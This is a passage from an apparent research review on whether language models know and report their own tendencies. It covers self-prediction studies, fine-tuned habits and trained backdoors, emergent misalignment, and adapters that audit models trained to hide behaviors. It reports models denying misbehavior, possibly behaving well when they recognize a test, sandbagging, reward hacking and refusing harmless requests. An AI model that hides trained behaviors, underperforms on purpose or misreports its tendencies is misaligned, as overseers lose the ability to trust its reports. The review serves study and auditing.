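| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | .28 |
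| Exact test items | The model, about itself | .24 |
| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | .28 |
| Exact test items | Average of the other models' answers about themselves | .35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | Nobody (cross-model mean) | .53 |

More information improved the models' predictions about themselves from .04 to .24, but asking about themselves rather than a generic agent did not help. When the models saw the exact items, asking about a generic agent worked slightly better, and the 95 percent interval for the difference (−.10 to .03) is consistent with at most a small advantage for asking about "you".

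Claude Sonnet 4 also predicted the models' behavior from their past rates better than the models predicted their own. That may be because it is better at extrapolating from a list of rates, so Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the six smaller models read the histories of all six. On average, their predictions correlated .24 with behavior when they read their own history and .25 when they read another model's. The histories were informative, but the models showed no special ability to interpret their own.

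The average of the other models' answers did better still, at .35. That doesn't mean the other models know more about the target than it does, because averaging cancels out individual errors. If k predictors each correlate r with the behavior and ρ with one another, their average has a correlation of

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With ten predictors, r = .25 and ρ = .40, this is .37, although no single predictor does better than .25. The .35 figure therefore shows that other models' self-descriptions can be used in place of the target's own, but not that any one of them is more accurate than the target's.

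The cross-model mean needs similar caution because it requires measurements of other models under the exact conditions in question, which nobody has for a new kind of situation. Blandfort and Pawar use it to find out how much of the behavior is common to all models, not as a standard that self-reports have to beat.

The identity transfer test avoids the problem with averages. It compares each model's predictions about itself, made with the exact items in view, with the measured behavior of every model. If a prediction draws on self-knowledge, it should match the predicting model's behavior better than it matches other models' behavior. The predictions correlated .27 with the model's own behavior and .25 with other models' behavior, a self-advantage of .02. In the conditions used to choose settings, the advantage was larger on PropensityBench (.21) and Capability (.17), but it fell to −.11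 and .03 on the test split.

Identity transfer also helps answer an objection to the generic-agent question. A model might answer a question about AI agents in general by imagining what it would do itself. Its answers about itself and about agents in general would then draw on the same self-knowledge, so equal scores would not show that self-knowledge is missing. But in that case both kinds of answer should fit the model's own behavior clearly better than other models' behavior, and they fit it hardly any better.

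When Blandfort and Pawar had models predict how another named model would do on exam questions, the predictions fitted the predictor's own results (.28) better than that model's results (.21). Reading a question probably triggers some of the same processing as answering it, and this affects the prediction whichever model it is about. The effect resembles the self-simulation that may explain why models can predict their own short answers, but it gives a model no particular insight when it predicts its own results.

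When models don't see the exact items, their self-reports resemble one another more than they resemble behavior. Among the smaller models, self-reports on DiscrimEval correlated .74 with other models' self-reports and .35 with the reporting model's own behavior. These figures come from the conditions used to choose settings. On the test split, the correlation with behavior was −.11. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about such assistants and present it in the first person.

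### How much a model could know about itself in particular

Failing to find self-knowledge means little if the models all behave alike, because a good general theory of AI assistants would then predict each of them almost perfectly. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the reliable variation between conditions is specific to one model:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the cross-model mean, and c is the noise ceiling. For example, with r = .60 and c = .80, the share is 1 − .56 = .44.

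The share was about .04 for Capability, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. It was about .10 for reward hacking, .62 for PropensityBench, .69 for airline hand-offs, .76 for DiscrimEval and .97 for airline policy. Sycophancy and MASK were in the middle range. A null result on Capability therefore provides almost no evidence about self-knowledge, since even a model that knew itself perfectly would have little chance to show it. Where the share is high, a model with self-knowledge should clearly outperform a generic answer.

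The airline tests are the weakest measurements, though they would otherwise be the best place to look for such an advantage. With seven conditions, chance typically moves a correlation by about .4. On airline policy, the cross-model mean correlated .32 with behavior on the conditions used for choosing settings and −.09 on the test split, so the estimate of .97 could easily have come out lower. The "exact items" for these tests also contain only the start of a conversation, and a model may fail to predict the next dozen exchanges for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

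DiscrimEval provides better evidence because its specific share is high, it has 33 test conditions, and the model sees everything that defines each decision. Predictions about the model itself scored .26, as did the generic-agent question, while the average of other models' answers scored .29. Even here, only seven of the twelve entries behaved reliably enough to score.

The specific share also depends on which models are in the pool. If the pool included a close relative of every model, the cross-model mean would predict each one better and the share would fall, even though no model had changed. The share is also an upper limit on how much a model can report about what is specific to it, because a model may have stable quirks that it cannot report.

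After controlling for the cross-model mean, predictions from the exact items still correlated .12 with behavior (95 percent interval .05 to .20), mostly because of DiscrimEval (.15) and sycophancy (.21). Direct self-reports had no detectable correlation with behavior after the same control (.04, interval −.06 to .14). A partial correlation of .12 accounts for only about 1.4 percent of the remaining variation, so it is of little practical use, but it leaves open the possibility of some self-knowledge.

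It could also come from reading the items well. A model may notice that a question is unusually easy to argue about, which the other models' average behavior may only partly reflect. To separate these explanations, Blandfort and Pawar subtracted each model's generic answer from its answer about itself and tested whether the difference predicted how the model departed from the others. They did this for two wordings of the question, with and without the exact items. The four correlations were between −.03 and .05, and every interval included zero. This is the study's most direct evidence against self-knowledge, though it comes only from the six smaller models.

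### What changes when the question is about "you"

Models gave different rates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, the rates they gave for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower (interval 11 to 19). When they could see the exact items, the difference was 9 points. The table shows how far each kind of answer was from the measured rate when models had only a description.

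| Evaluation | Error, about itself | Error, about AI agents in general | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| MASK | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Airline policy | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Airline hand-offs | −38 | −11 | −27 |
| DiscrimEval | −2 | −5 | +3 |
| Capability | −8 | −15 | +7 |

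The figures are in percentage points, and rounding explains the small discrepancies. The shift reverses for Capability, where a high rate reflects well on the model, and nearly vanishes for DiscrimEval, where the score is a difference between groups and neither direction is flattering. This is the clearest effect of evaluativeness in language models so far, because the behavior and its description stay the same and only the subject of the question changes. The large shift for hand-offs fits this pattern less well, since passing a difficult customer to a human is often the right thing to do. Perhaps models treat a hand-off as a sign that they failed to handle the customer.

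A model that describes itself more favorably than other AI agents may still be accurate about itself. On reward hacking, models were almost right about their own average rate and far too pessimistic about other agents. Over all nine evaluations, the generic-agent question had less overall bias than the question about the model itself (−7 points, compared with −19), but its typical error was slightly larger (27 points, compared with 25). Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question with exact items as the best calibrated of their questions. Its average bias of only −2 points supports this, but its typical error of 24 points is no better than the 23 points for the question about the model itself. A developer could not correct self-reports by adding a fixed amount, because the errors range from 2 to 42 points depending on the behavior.

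Part of the shift may come from how models interpret the question. "How often would you do this?" can sound like a request for a policy, which makes "never" a natural reply, whereas a question about AI agents in general is a request for an estimate. When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the final question, 72 percent of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of answers about AI agents. A flat "I would not" may express an intention more than a forecast, but it will still mislead anyone who relies on it as a forecast.

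More explicit questions made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself on reward hacking fell from 75 percent to zero when the behavior was explained as picking a wrong answer for points. So a developer who defines a misbehavior precisely may get a less informative answer.

Paired comparisons partly avoid the problem, because the model picks which of two situations would make it more likely to show the behavior, without having to report any particular rate. These choices correlated .22 with behavior, compared with .04 for direct self-reports from the same kind of description. On PropensityBench, where every model denied it would misbehave in any condition, the correlation for paired comparisons was .21. A model's comparisons can therefore give some information about where a behavior is more likely, even when the model denies the behavior outright.

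Paired comparisons worked much better for some models than for others, averaging .45 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and .42 for Claude Sonnet 5, both with reasoning on, but only .02 to .03 for the two Llama models. None of the fifteen methods used paired comparisons to ask about AI agents in general, so the improvement may come entirely from general knowledge of which situations tempt assistants.

Other ways around the denials mostly failed. In a list experiment, a technique from survey research, the respondent reports only how many behaviors on a list apply, and the researcher compares lists with and without the sensitive behavior. The estimates had an average correlation of .00 with behavior. Asking in slang and adding that models do this all the time raised the correlation between Llama 4 Maverick's reports and its behavior on PropensityBench to about .47, but this wording did not work for other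 models.

Some of the denials were correct. GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in the PropensityBench test conditions, and neither did Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on. Blandfort and Pawar had to drop these cases because a correlation can't be calculated without variation, so their figures leave out several of the models whose blanket denials matched their behavior. The denials are still poor evidence, since models that did misbehave gave the same ones. The good behavior may also be unreliable evidence. A model that recognized the scenario as a test and behaved well for that reason would misbehave less in the test than in real use, and the study can't detect this.

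### Whether stronger models know themselves better

On the four evaluations suitable for comparing all the models, the larger models' self-reports were only .02 better than the smaller models' (interval −.12 to .17). When given the exact items, the larger models averaged .36 and the smaller models .32. The larger models' predictions also fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as they fit the larger models' own behavior. Turning on reasoning improved the item-based predictions of two of the three large models, but it also improved their generic answers.

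The interval is too wide to rule out a useful improvement. Blandfort and Pawar had expected to set a tighter limit on any gain, so this was one of the three outcomes that failed. Across the twelve entries, a model's exam accuracy correlated .48 with the accuracy of its self-reports (p ≈ .12). That may be chance, or a trend that twelve entries, six of them pairs of the same weights, are too few to confirm.

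Ackerman found stronger evidence in newer models of a different kind of self-knowledge, the ability to anticipate and use the answer they would give to a particular question. A model could improve at this by simulating its answer more accurately, without getting any better at estimating how often it behaves a certain way across many situations.

More recent models still seem to lack some basic information about themselves. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) describes quick experiments in which the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt identifying them, knew their family but not their version or tier. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on an index of general capability. The models barely changed their estimates when given web access and the ability to test themselves with code. Most of the changes came from working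 out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be a later model.

Variengien suggests that models' self-descriptions come more from text about earlier AI systems than from their own behavior, and Blandfort and Pawar explain their results the same way. The experiments support this explanation mainly by showing that a model can complete a great deal of difficult work in training and still describe itself as a less capable system. But capability is not a disposition, and a model that can't report its version number may still be able to describe its habits accurately.

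No direct replication of Blandfort and Pawar's study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest independent check is the experiment in which Zeng and colleagues asked trained models to predict each other and found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. The questions were about the effects of editing a single prompt, so the experiment did not test dispositions across situations.

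Kocielnik and colleagues, however, found that self-reports from 11 leading models did agree with behavior measured in separate conversations when the specific behavior, unlike sycophancy, depended on something more stable than the immediate prompt. This suggests that Blandfort and Pawar's average of .04 may include a few dispositions that models can report. The generic-agent question would show whether this agreement reflects knowledge of the particular model.

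### Training a model on its own record

Perhaps models lack this knowledge only because nobody has taught it to them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own answers to yes-or-no questions. They chose to teach the acquiescence gap because it differs from one model to another. This gap is how much more often a model endorses a behavior when that requires answering "yes" than when it requires answering "no". They then tested the models on 40 categories of question excluded from the training.

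| Model | Own gap, before training | New gap, after training | Old gap, after training | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | .46 | .93 | .74 | .27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .76 | .95 | .94 | .05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .76 | .85 | .95 | .12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −.17 | .72 | .71 | .04 |

The first three columns of figures show how well each model's predictions correlated with its behavior. All four models improved, but the training also changed the behavior they were learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. If a developer measures a model's behavior and trains the model on the results, the training can make those results out of date. Measuring and training again may change the behavior again, and the description becomes accurate only if these changes shrink toward zero.

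Qwen is a clear example of the problem, because after training it described its old behavior better than its new behavior. Llama's behavior changed most, but its predictions fitted its new behavior much better than its old behavior, so they seem to reflect most of the change. Blandfort and Pawar nevertheless write that Llama also partly describes the model it used to be.

Before training, Gemma and Qwen already predicted their own gaps with a score of .76, a result that deserves more attention than Blandfort and Pawar give it. The gaps hardly correlate across models, so a general theory of AI assistants should not predict them that well. The models may have reached .76 because they saw example questions and could simulate their own short answers to them. Having another model predict the same gaps would show how much of that score is specific to the model.

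The training did not produce broader self-knowledge. On DiscrimEval, Gemma's self-reports improved by .41, but the cross-model mean also improved by .12, because fine-tuning had made Gemma behave more like the other models. Subtracting this leaves a gain of .29, compared with .07 to .14 for the other three models. Sycophancy and Capability showed no consistent gains, and Gemma's self-reports on sycophancy fell from −.11 to −.34.

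Blandfort and Pawar also tried training models, as in *Looking Inward*, to predict properties of their responses to single prompts. Llama's accuracy on this task rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behavior barely changed, from .18 to .19. Three other models showed the same pattern. A model can therefore become much better at predicting individual responses without becoming better at describing its dispositions.

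### Why rates may be harder to report than responses

Blandfort and Pawar explain this split by proposing that a property of the next response is present in the forward pass (one run of the network's computation) that produces it, while no single forward pass contains a rate across situations. Training can make the model memorize a figure for one family of questions, but that will not help with a different family.

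Research on confidence fits this account. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. After training, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other subjects it tracked how consistently they would give the same answer. The ability to report how strongly they favor an answer generalized, and that information is plausibly present in a model while it processes the question. The ability to predict whether the answer is true, which depends on facts outside the model, stayed limited to questions close to the training data.

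The narrowness of Blandfort and Pawar's gains may come from their training method and not from how the network represents rates. They used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model this way on one kind of question about its behavior, it did not reliably improve on other kinds. When they used reinforcement learning instead, it often did, though unevenly.

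They suggest several experiments that could test their explanation:

- Show a model all the items of a condition at once and ask for the overall rate, then compare this with the average of its predictions for single items. If combining predictions is the difficulty, the overall figure should be worse. It could also be worse because models are bad at keeping track of many items, so the experiment should include the generic-agent question as a control.
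- Make the model write out its response to each item before it predicts its behavior. An improvement would mean that models can simulate themselves but don't do so unprompted.
- Train some models on rates and others on single responses, then test all of them on both. The explanation predicts almost no transfer in either direction.
- Train a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to predict a model's rates from its internal activity while it answers. If the probe succeeds where the model's own report fails, the information is present but the model does not put it into words.

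The probe is the most direct of these tests, but it would have to outperform a control classifier that reads only the question. Otherwise, the probe could have learned only that the question is about law and that the model often gives in on law questions, without finding any representation of the rate itself. Singh and colleagues found this kind of shortcut in earlier work on introspection.

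## What models can report about tendencies added by fine-tuning

The best evidence that models can describe their own tendencies comes from fine-tuning experiments. Researchers fine-tune a model on examples that show a new habit but never describe it, then ask the model about itself. Because the researchers chose the habit, they know the right answer, and the model is unlikely to guess it from general knowledge about AI assistants.

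### Habits that the training examples never name

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) introduced this test in *Tell Me About Yourself*. Some of their models learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50 percent chance of a large reward, to smaller certain rewards. Others learned to write code with security flaws, and others learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which the player has to get an unsuspecting person to say a target word, such as "ring", without using it first. The models could then describe what they had learned, with no examples of it in the conversation.

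In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three experiments on open models. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. They also tried steering vectors, fixed lists of numbers added to the network's internal activity. The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the added tendency.

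| Added tendency | Large adapter, all layers | Smallest adapter, one layer | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Writing insecure code | .82 | .85 | .87 |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | .72 | .66 | .66 |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | .68 | .56 | .61 |

A model could get some of these answers right by luck, since one question only asks whether it prefers risk or safety. Vectors trained for the wrong tendency provide a comparison. Vectors for insecure code led to correct answers about risk only 10 or 11 percent of the time, and vectors for risk led to correct answers about code 18 to 22 percent of the time. Disturbing the network alone therefore does not reliably produce the right description.

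But the questions were easier than the ones a user would want answered. Most asked only for the direction of a tendency, so a model that takes 60 percent of gambles and one that takes all of them could both correctly answer "risk". One question stated that the model had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way and asked which way, a hint that someone asking an ordinary assistant about its habits couldn't provide.

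Tendencies that depend on a trigger are harder for models to report. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor into Google's Gemma 3 12B, so that it took risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model learned the behavior almost perfectly, including on new examples, but when asked whether it had a backdoor, it did worse than before the training. Betley and colleagues had better results on this test, so the failure may depend on the model or the training method. It still shows that a model can learn when to do something without becoming able to report that it does so.

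### Stating the weights behind a choice

A model that calls itself risky has only picked one of two words. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more detail. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed on five attributes, and for each character the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character preferred whichever option had the higher score:

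score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is the value of an attribute, such as ceiling height, on a common scale, and each w is that attribute's weight. The training data for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini included 50 choices per character but did not state the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used regression to estimate how heavily they weighted each attribute. The estimated weights closely matched the intended ones (r = .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini). In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The researchers also trained the models further to report the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from the models' choices.

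| Preferences and stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Added preferences, reports from the original model | .10 | −.01 |
| Added preferences, after learning the choices | .54 | .50 |
| Added preferences, after practice in reporting | .74 | .75 |
| Preferences that nobody trained in, before practice | .46 | .40 |
| Preferences that nobody trained in, after practice | .71 | .70 |

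The original models' reports act as a control. The original GPT-4o did not do nearly as well, so common sense about condos does not explain the .54. The models also never saw their own choices while reporting, so they could not have inferred the weights from those choices. The figures after practice are close to the best this training could be expected to produce. The training taught the models to state the intended weights, and even perfect reports of those would correlate only .84 or .87 with the weights the models used.

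The last two rows are the most relevant to ordinary models because they cover the models' own preferences, but they are also the weakest evidence of self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues measured these preferences by having the models make choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would pick. Because the preferences were not set by random weights, a model can report many of them by knowing what most people would want. Another model could probably do the same, but the experiment did not test this. Practice may also have taught the models to use the scale from −100 to 100 more sensibly, which would improve the correlation without any new self-knowledge.

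*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which repeated the experiment on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, gives some support to this doubt. All but the smallest model reported their existing preferences better than chance, but signs that a model could report the random ones appeared only at 32 billion parameters. Existing preferences therefore seem easier to report, as one would expect if general knowledge helps.

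### One change that alters both behavior and description

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not be introspecting. Teaching a model a preference may also teach it to report that preference. A single change to the network would then alter both what the model does and how it describes itself, without the description being based on the behavior. For example, a push toward the concept of risk would make a model choose the riskier gamble and also make it more likely to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers.

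Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning can work in this way. They examined what a one-layer adapter added to Gemma's internal activity while the model read its training examples and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly all lay along the same line, so the adapter was pushing the network in one direction regardless of the text. They then trained a single steering vector in place of the adapter, and the model described itself as risky or safe about as accurately as it had with the adapter. In the model trained to play safe, the ten words most closely associated with the direction included "cautious" and "lowering", but also "clarinet".

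Bozoukov and colleagues extended this result to insecure code and Make Me Say. They also found that the directions for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and that removing one from the other made little difference to the reports. These findings fit better with a model learning to describe each new habit separately than with fine-tuning switching on a general ability to observe itself.

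However, a push toward one familiar concept doesn't easily explain the results of Plunkett and colleagues. Their models learned 500 separate weights, and no single concept covers both Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings and Thor's preferences about refrigerators. Training would have to create a separate link between behavior and description for each character, which is possible but much less simple. The replication also found that choices and reports can improve at different times, whereas they should improve together if one fixed change causes both. In its 32-billion-parameter model, further training improved the choices only modestly, to a score of 0.92, while the accuracy of the reports rose sharply to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

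In models without an added habit, choices and self-descriptions may have largely separate causes. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) extracted directions from models' own choices in gambling tasks and used them to steer answers to personality questionnaires. As a group, these directions moved the answers by 1.8 standard deviations of the control effect, about as little as control directions did. Directions for a risk-taking disposition moved them by 7.1 standard deviations on a Big Five questionnaire and 5.8 on a risk questionnaire. If this holds more widely, fine-tuning creates or strengthens a link between choosing and self-description, rather than revealing one that all models have.

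Morris and Plunkett (2025) argue in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that, to settle whether a model is introspecting, researchers would have to change an internal state in a way that could produce a correct report only through that state. Fine-tuning is not precise enough for this, because it adjusts whatever weights reduce the training error, including any that affect self-description.

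Someone who only wants to know how a model behaves may not care whether it introspects. If the model's report and its behavior have the same cause, the report is still good evidence of the behavior, unless something changes one without changing the other, as further training can.

### When later training reverses the behavior

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it harmful much more generally, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning them on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. They then tried to undo it by fine-tuning on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the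 models to assess themselves, for example as good or evil. In one indirect test, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the two traits.

| Average score, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia models, behavior | .71 | .43 |
| Trivia models, self-assessment | .62 | .14 |
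| Code models, behavior | .39 | .24 |
| Code models, self-assessment | .36 | .23 |

Before any of this training, the models' average behavior score was .07. Across all 15 versions, self-assessment and behavior had a strong rank correlation (.79), but much of it probably comes from the large difference between the original models and the deliberately damaged ones.

The trivia models' self-assessments recovered much more than their behavior did. The full-sized GPT-4.1's behavior improved greatly, from .80 to .18. But the published averages imply that the two smaller models' behavior improved only from about .67 to .56, while their self-assessments averaged at most about .22. A developer who relied on those self-assessments would have thought the smaller models were nearly repaired.

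The scales exaggerate the gap somewhat, because Vaugrante and colleagues scored each model on the most harmful of its ten responses to each prompt, whereas a self-assessment presumably concerns typical behavior. A model that rarely misbehaves could then look worse than it describes itself. But they used the same scoring before and after the corrective training, so it doesn't easily explain why self-assessments fell so much while the smaller models' behavior changed so little. Corrective training seems to have changed these models' self-descriptions more easily than their behavior.

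*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested another link between a model's self-knowledge and its behavior. Misalignment training generally made models worse at recognizing their own writing, and training them to recognize it again largely reversed the misalignment. But ordinary corrective training and training on exam questions both worked about as well, so the benefit may have little to do with self-knowledge.

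### Training models to disclose added behavior

Models rarely report an added habit when the question doesn't direct them to it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models habits such as downplaying fire safety or introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. When asked open questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics, Qwen3 models of three sizes disclosed the habit less than 10 percent of the time. Betley and colleagues asked about the right subject from the start, which may explain much of the difference in success.

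Researchers have therefore trained adapters that make a model report what fine-tuning added. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) created 4,760 small modifications to a model, each of which made it bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when a secret code appeared. They trained a single adapter to name the topic on all but 100 of these modifications, then tested it on those 100. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers with the adapter scored 4.76, while the modified models scored 1.21 when asked directly. The adapter also worked with unfamiliar kinds of trigger. However, an adapter trained to name topics failed to summarize news that a model had learned, and one trained to summarize news failed to name topics.

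Shenoy and colleagues used a wider range of habits. On held-out examples, their adapter raised disclosure to 37.7 percent in the smallest Qwen3 model and 77.3 percent in the largest. They also tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were trained not to confess them. An auditing agent using the adapter included the right behavior among its ten guesses 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool. Even adding a single vector at one layer more than doubled disclosure in one model. They take this as a sign that the network already contains information about the habit and that a small intervention is enough for the model to report it.

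The adapters also report habits that models don't have. When Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that secretly underperformed on purpose, 33.0 percent of the adapter's responses mentioned such behavior, compared with 15.8 percent for similar models without it. If one model in ten has the habit, a single such response raises the probability for a given model only from 10 to about 19 percent:

0.10 × 0.330 / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) = 0.19

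The adapter's reports also depend on its training data. Adding many models with harmless habits to the training set cut disclosure of misaligned behavior on AuditBench from 40.5 to 25.6 percent.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter of Shenoy and colleagues worked inconsistently. With it, models reported a habit of inserting French phrases for every set of questions, but they never reported a habit of switching entirely to French and almost always named a wrong behavior in its place. Kutsyk and Zieliński built a separate adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. They computed the average difference between the network's activity on that data and on ordinary prompts, then trained the adapter to keep this difference active while the model answered questions about itself. Under their scoring,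 which counted a success if any of five answers was right, the average score rose from .39 to .66. False claims fell from 59 to 29 percent of responses according to an LLM judge, though independent raters found a smaller reduction.

This method deliberately creates the common cause that the deflationary explanation describes. The adapter activates the pattern behind the behavior, and the model then produces a description. A random pattern of the same general shape produced no correct reports. The reports depend on what the model has learned, not just on the data, because they were rare until the model had learned to switch to French on cue. When it did so weakly or not at all (a score of .26 or less), the hit rate was at most .08. Once the score reached .70, the hit rate was above .50.

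*Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2025) found that training models to admit factual mistakes also made them disclose hidden objectives, but those objectives came from the models' instructions, not from fine-tuning.

### Why ordinary tendencies are harder to report

These results are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that ordinary self-reports correlate only .04 with behavior. The experiments cover different tendencies, and those added by fine-tuning are easier to report because they are strong, recent, narrow and unusual among assistants.

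The strength and unusualness of a tendency matter partly because self-reports correlate less with behavior when models differ little, as they do for human traits on which people vary little. If self-reports have random errors with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, they will correlate .89 with behavior among fine-tuned models whose rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, but only .32 among ordinary assistants whose rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. So part of the contrast between fine-tuned models and ordinary assistants could arise even if models knew their ordinary tendencies just as well as their added ones. Accurate reports of unusual tendencies are also easier to recognize, because a generic description of an assistant will be wrong.

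Recency probably matters because nothing has since trained the model to describe itself differently. Developers teach an assistant its ordinary habits while also teaching it to see itself as helpful and harmless, and Kutsyk and Zieliński suggest that models describe themselves this way by default. Shenoy and colleagues compared habits added after their adapter's training with the same habits already present in the model throughout that training. Disclosure rates were 22 and 26 percent for the habits added later, but 8 and 10 percent for those already present. The adapter still did better than direct questioning, which got no disclosures, but the drop suggests that an adapter is less able to report habits that have always been part of the model.

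Narrowness is the least certain of the four, because the models Vaugrante and colleagues studied became harmful in many ways and still described themselves as harmful. Perhaps it matters more that a single familiar concept, such as "risky" or "evil", describes the change. A habit that is narrow because it depends on a hidden trigger is harder to report.

A preference weight may also be easier to report than a rate because the model uses it every time it makes the relevant choice. That would fit Blandfort and Pawar's suggestion that models can learn to report what is present in a single computation. None of these studies varied the four features separately, so the ranking in the table below is inferred from their results, not measured.

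| Disposition | What it shares with added habits | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A company's new house style, used in every answer | Strong, recent, narrow and often unusual | Little, unless it depends on a trigger |
| Favoring risky options after training on such choices | Strong, recent and covered by a familiar concept | Little, if the model does it consistently |
| Wordiness | Appears in most answers and has a simple name | Common among assistants and seldom recent |
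| Refusing harmless requests | May be strong and recent after new safety training | Appears only with some requests |
| Giving in to pushback | Has a simple name | Common, and depends on the user objecting and on the subject |
| Lying under pressure | Has a simple name | Depends on the situation, and developers train models to call themselves honest |

A company that fine-tunes a model can make self-reports more useful by asking the same specific questions before and after. Any bias that the training doesn't affect cancels out, so a large change in the answers is a good reason to look for a change in behavior. Unchanged answers are much weaker evidence that behavior stayed the same, because models can learn a triggered behavior without reporting it. A return to the old answers after corrective training is also weak evidence that the old behavior has returned, as the smaller GPT-4.1 models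 show.

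## Deference and caution

Most people who ask an assistant about itself have not fine-tuned it, so they are asking about habits that came with the product. Two of these habits, deference and caution, matter to nearly everyone. Each term covers several dispositions, and a model may report one accurately but not another.

### What the two words cover

A deferential assistant may drop a correct answer when the user objects, follow instructions closely, or withhold its judgment. A cautious one may refuse harmful requests, refuse harmless requests that look harmful (over-refusal), hedge its claims, add disclaimers, or avoid risk when it makes choices or uses tools.

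Nobody seems to have collected ratings of how observable and evaluative these tendencies are, as John and Robins did for human traits, so the placements in the table are inferences. Contreras's raters agreed fairly well about the guardedness and verbosity of single responses but poorly about their deference, and this agreement is the closest thing to a measurement.

| Disposition | How easy it is to see | How evaluative it is |
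|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer under pushback | Easy for someone who knows the answer, hard for the mistaken user | Strongly: a fault |
| Following instructions | Easy if the result can be checked | Moderately: a virtue, unless the instruction is harmful |
| Withholding judgment | Hard, because a missing opinion leaves no trace | Fairly neutral |
| Refusing harmful requests | Easy | Strongly: a virtue |
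| Refusing harmless requests | The refusal is easy to see, but calling it a mistake takes judgment | Strongly: a fault |
| Hedging | Easy | Fairly neutral |
| Adding disclaimers | Easy | Mildly undesirable |
| Avoiding risk in choices | Hard to see in any one choice | Depends on the stakes |
| Avoiding risk in tool use | Hard for users, who mostly see the result and not the steps | Strongly: a virtue |

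If the two properties worked in models as they do in people, models would report their hedging and disclaimers most accurately, and their caving and misuse of tools least accurately.

Some evidence suggests that these are separate dispositions. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, found that a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts barely predicts how easily it complies with harmful ones. Hedging and refusing also appear to be separate. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 90 percent of refusals were explicit and none contained a hedge.

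This limits what any answer to "How cautious are you?" can convey. Suppose caution is the average of k tendencies that vary equally and correlate ρ with one another. The correlation between that average and any one of them is

r = √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

If overall caution combines two unrelated tendencies equally, and one of them is refusing harmless requests, then even models that reported their overall caution perfectly would give answers that correlate only .71 with how often they do so.

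### Broad personality questionnaires

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 assistants a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals), then compared the answers with the models' behavior in tasks adapted from psychology. Two of those tasks relate to deference and caution.

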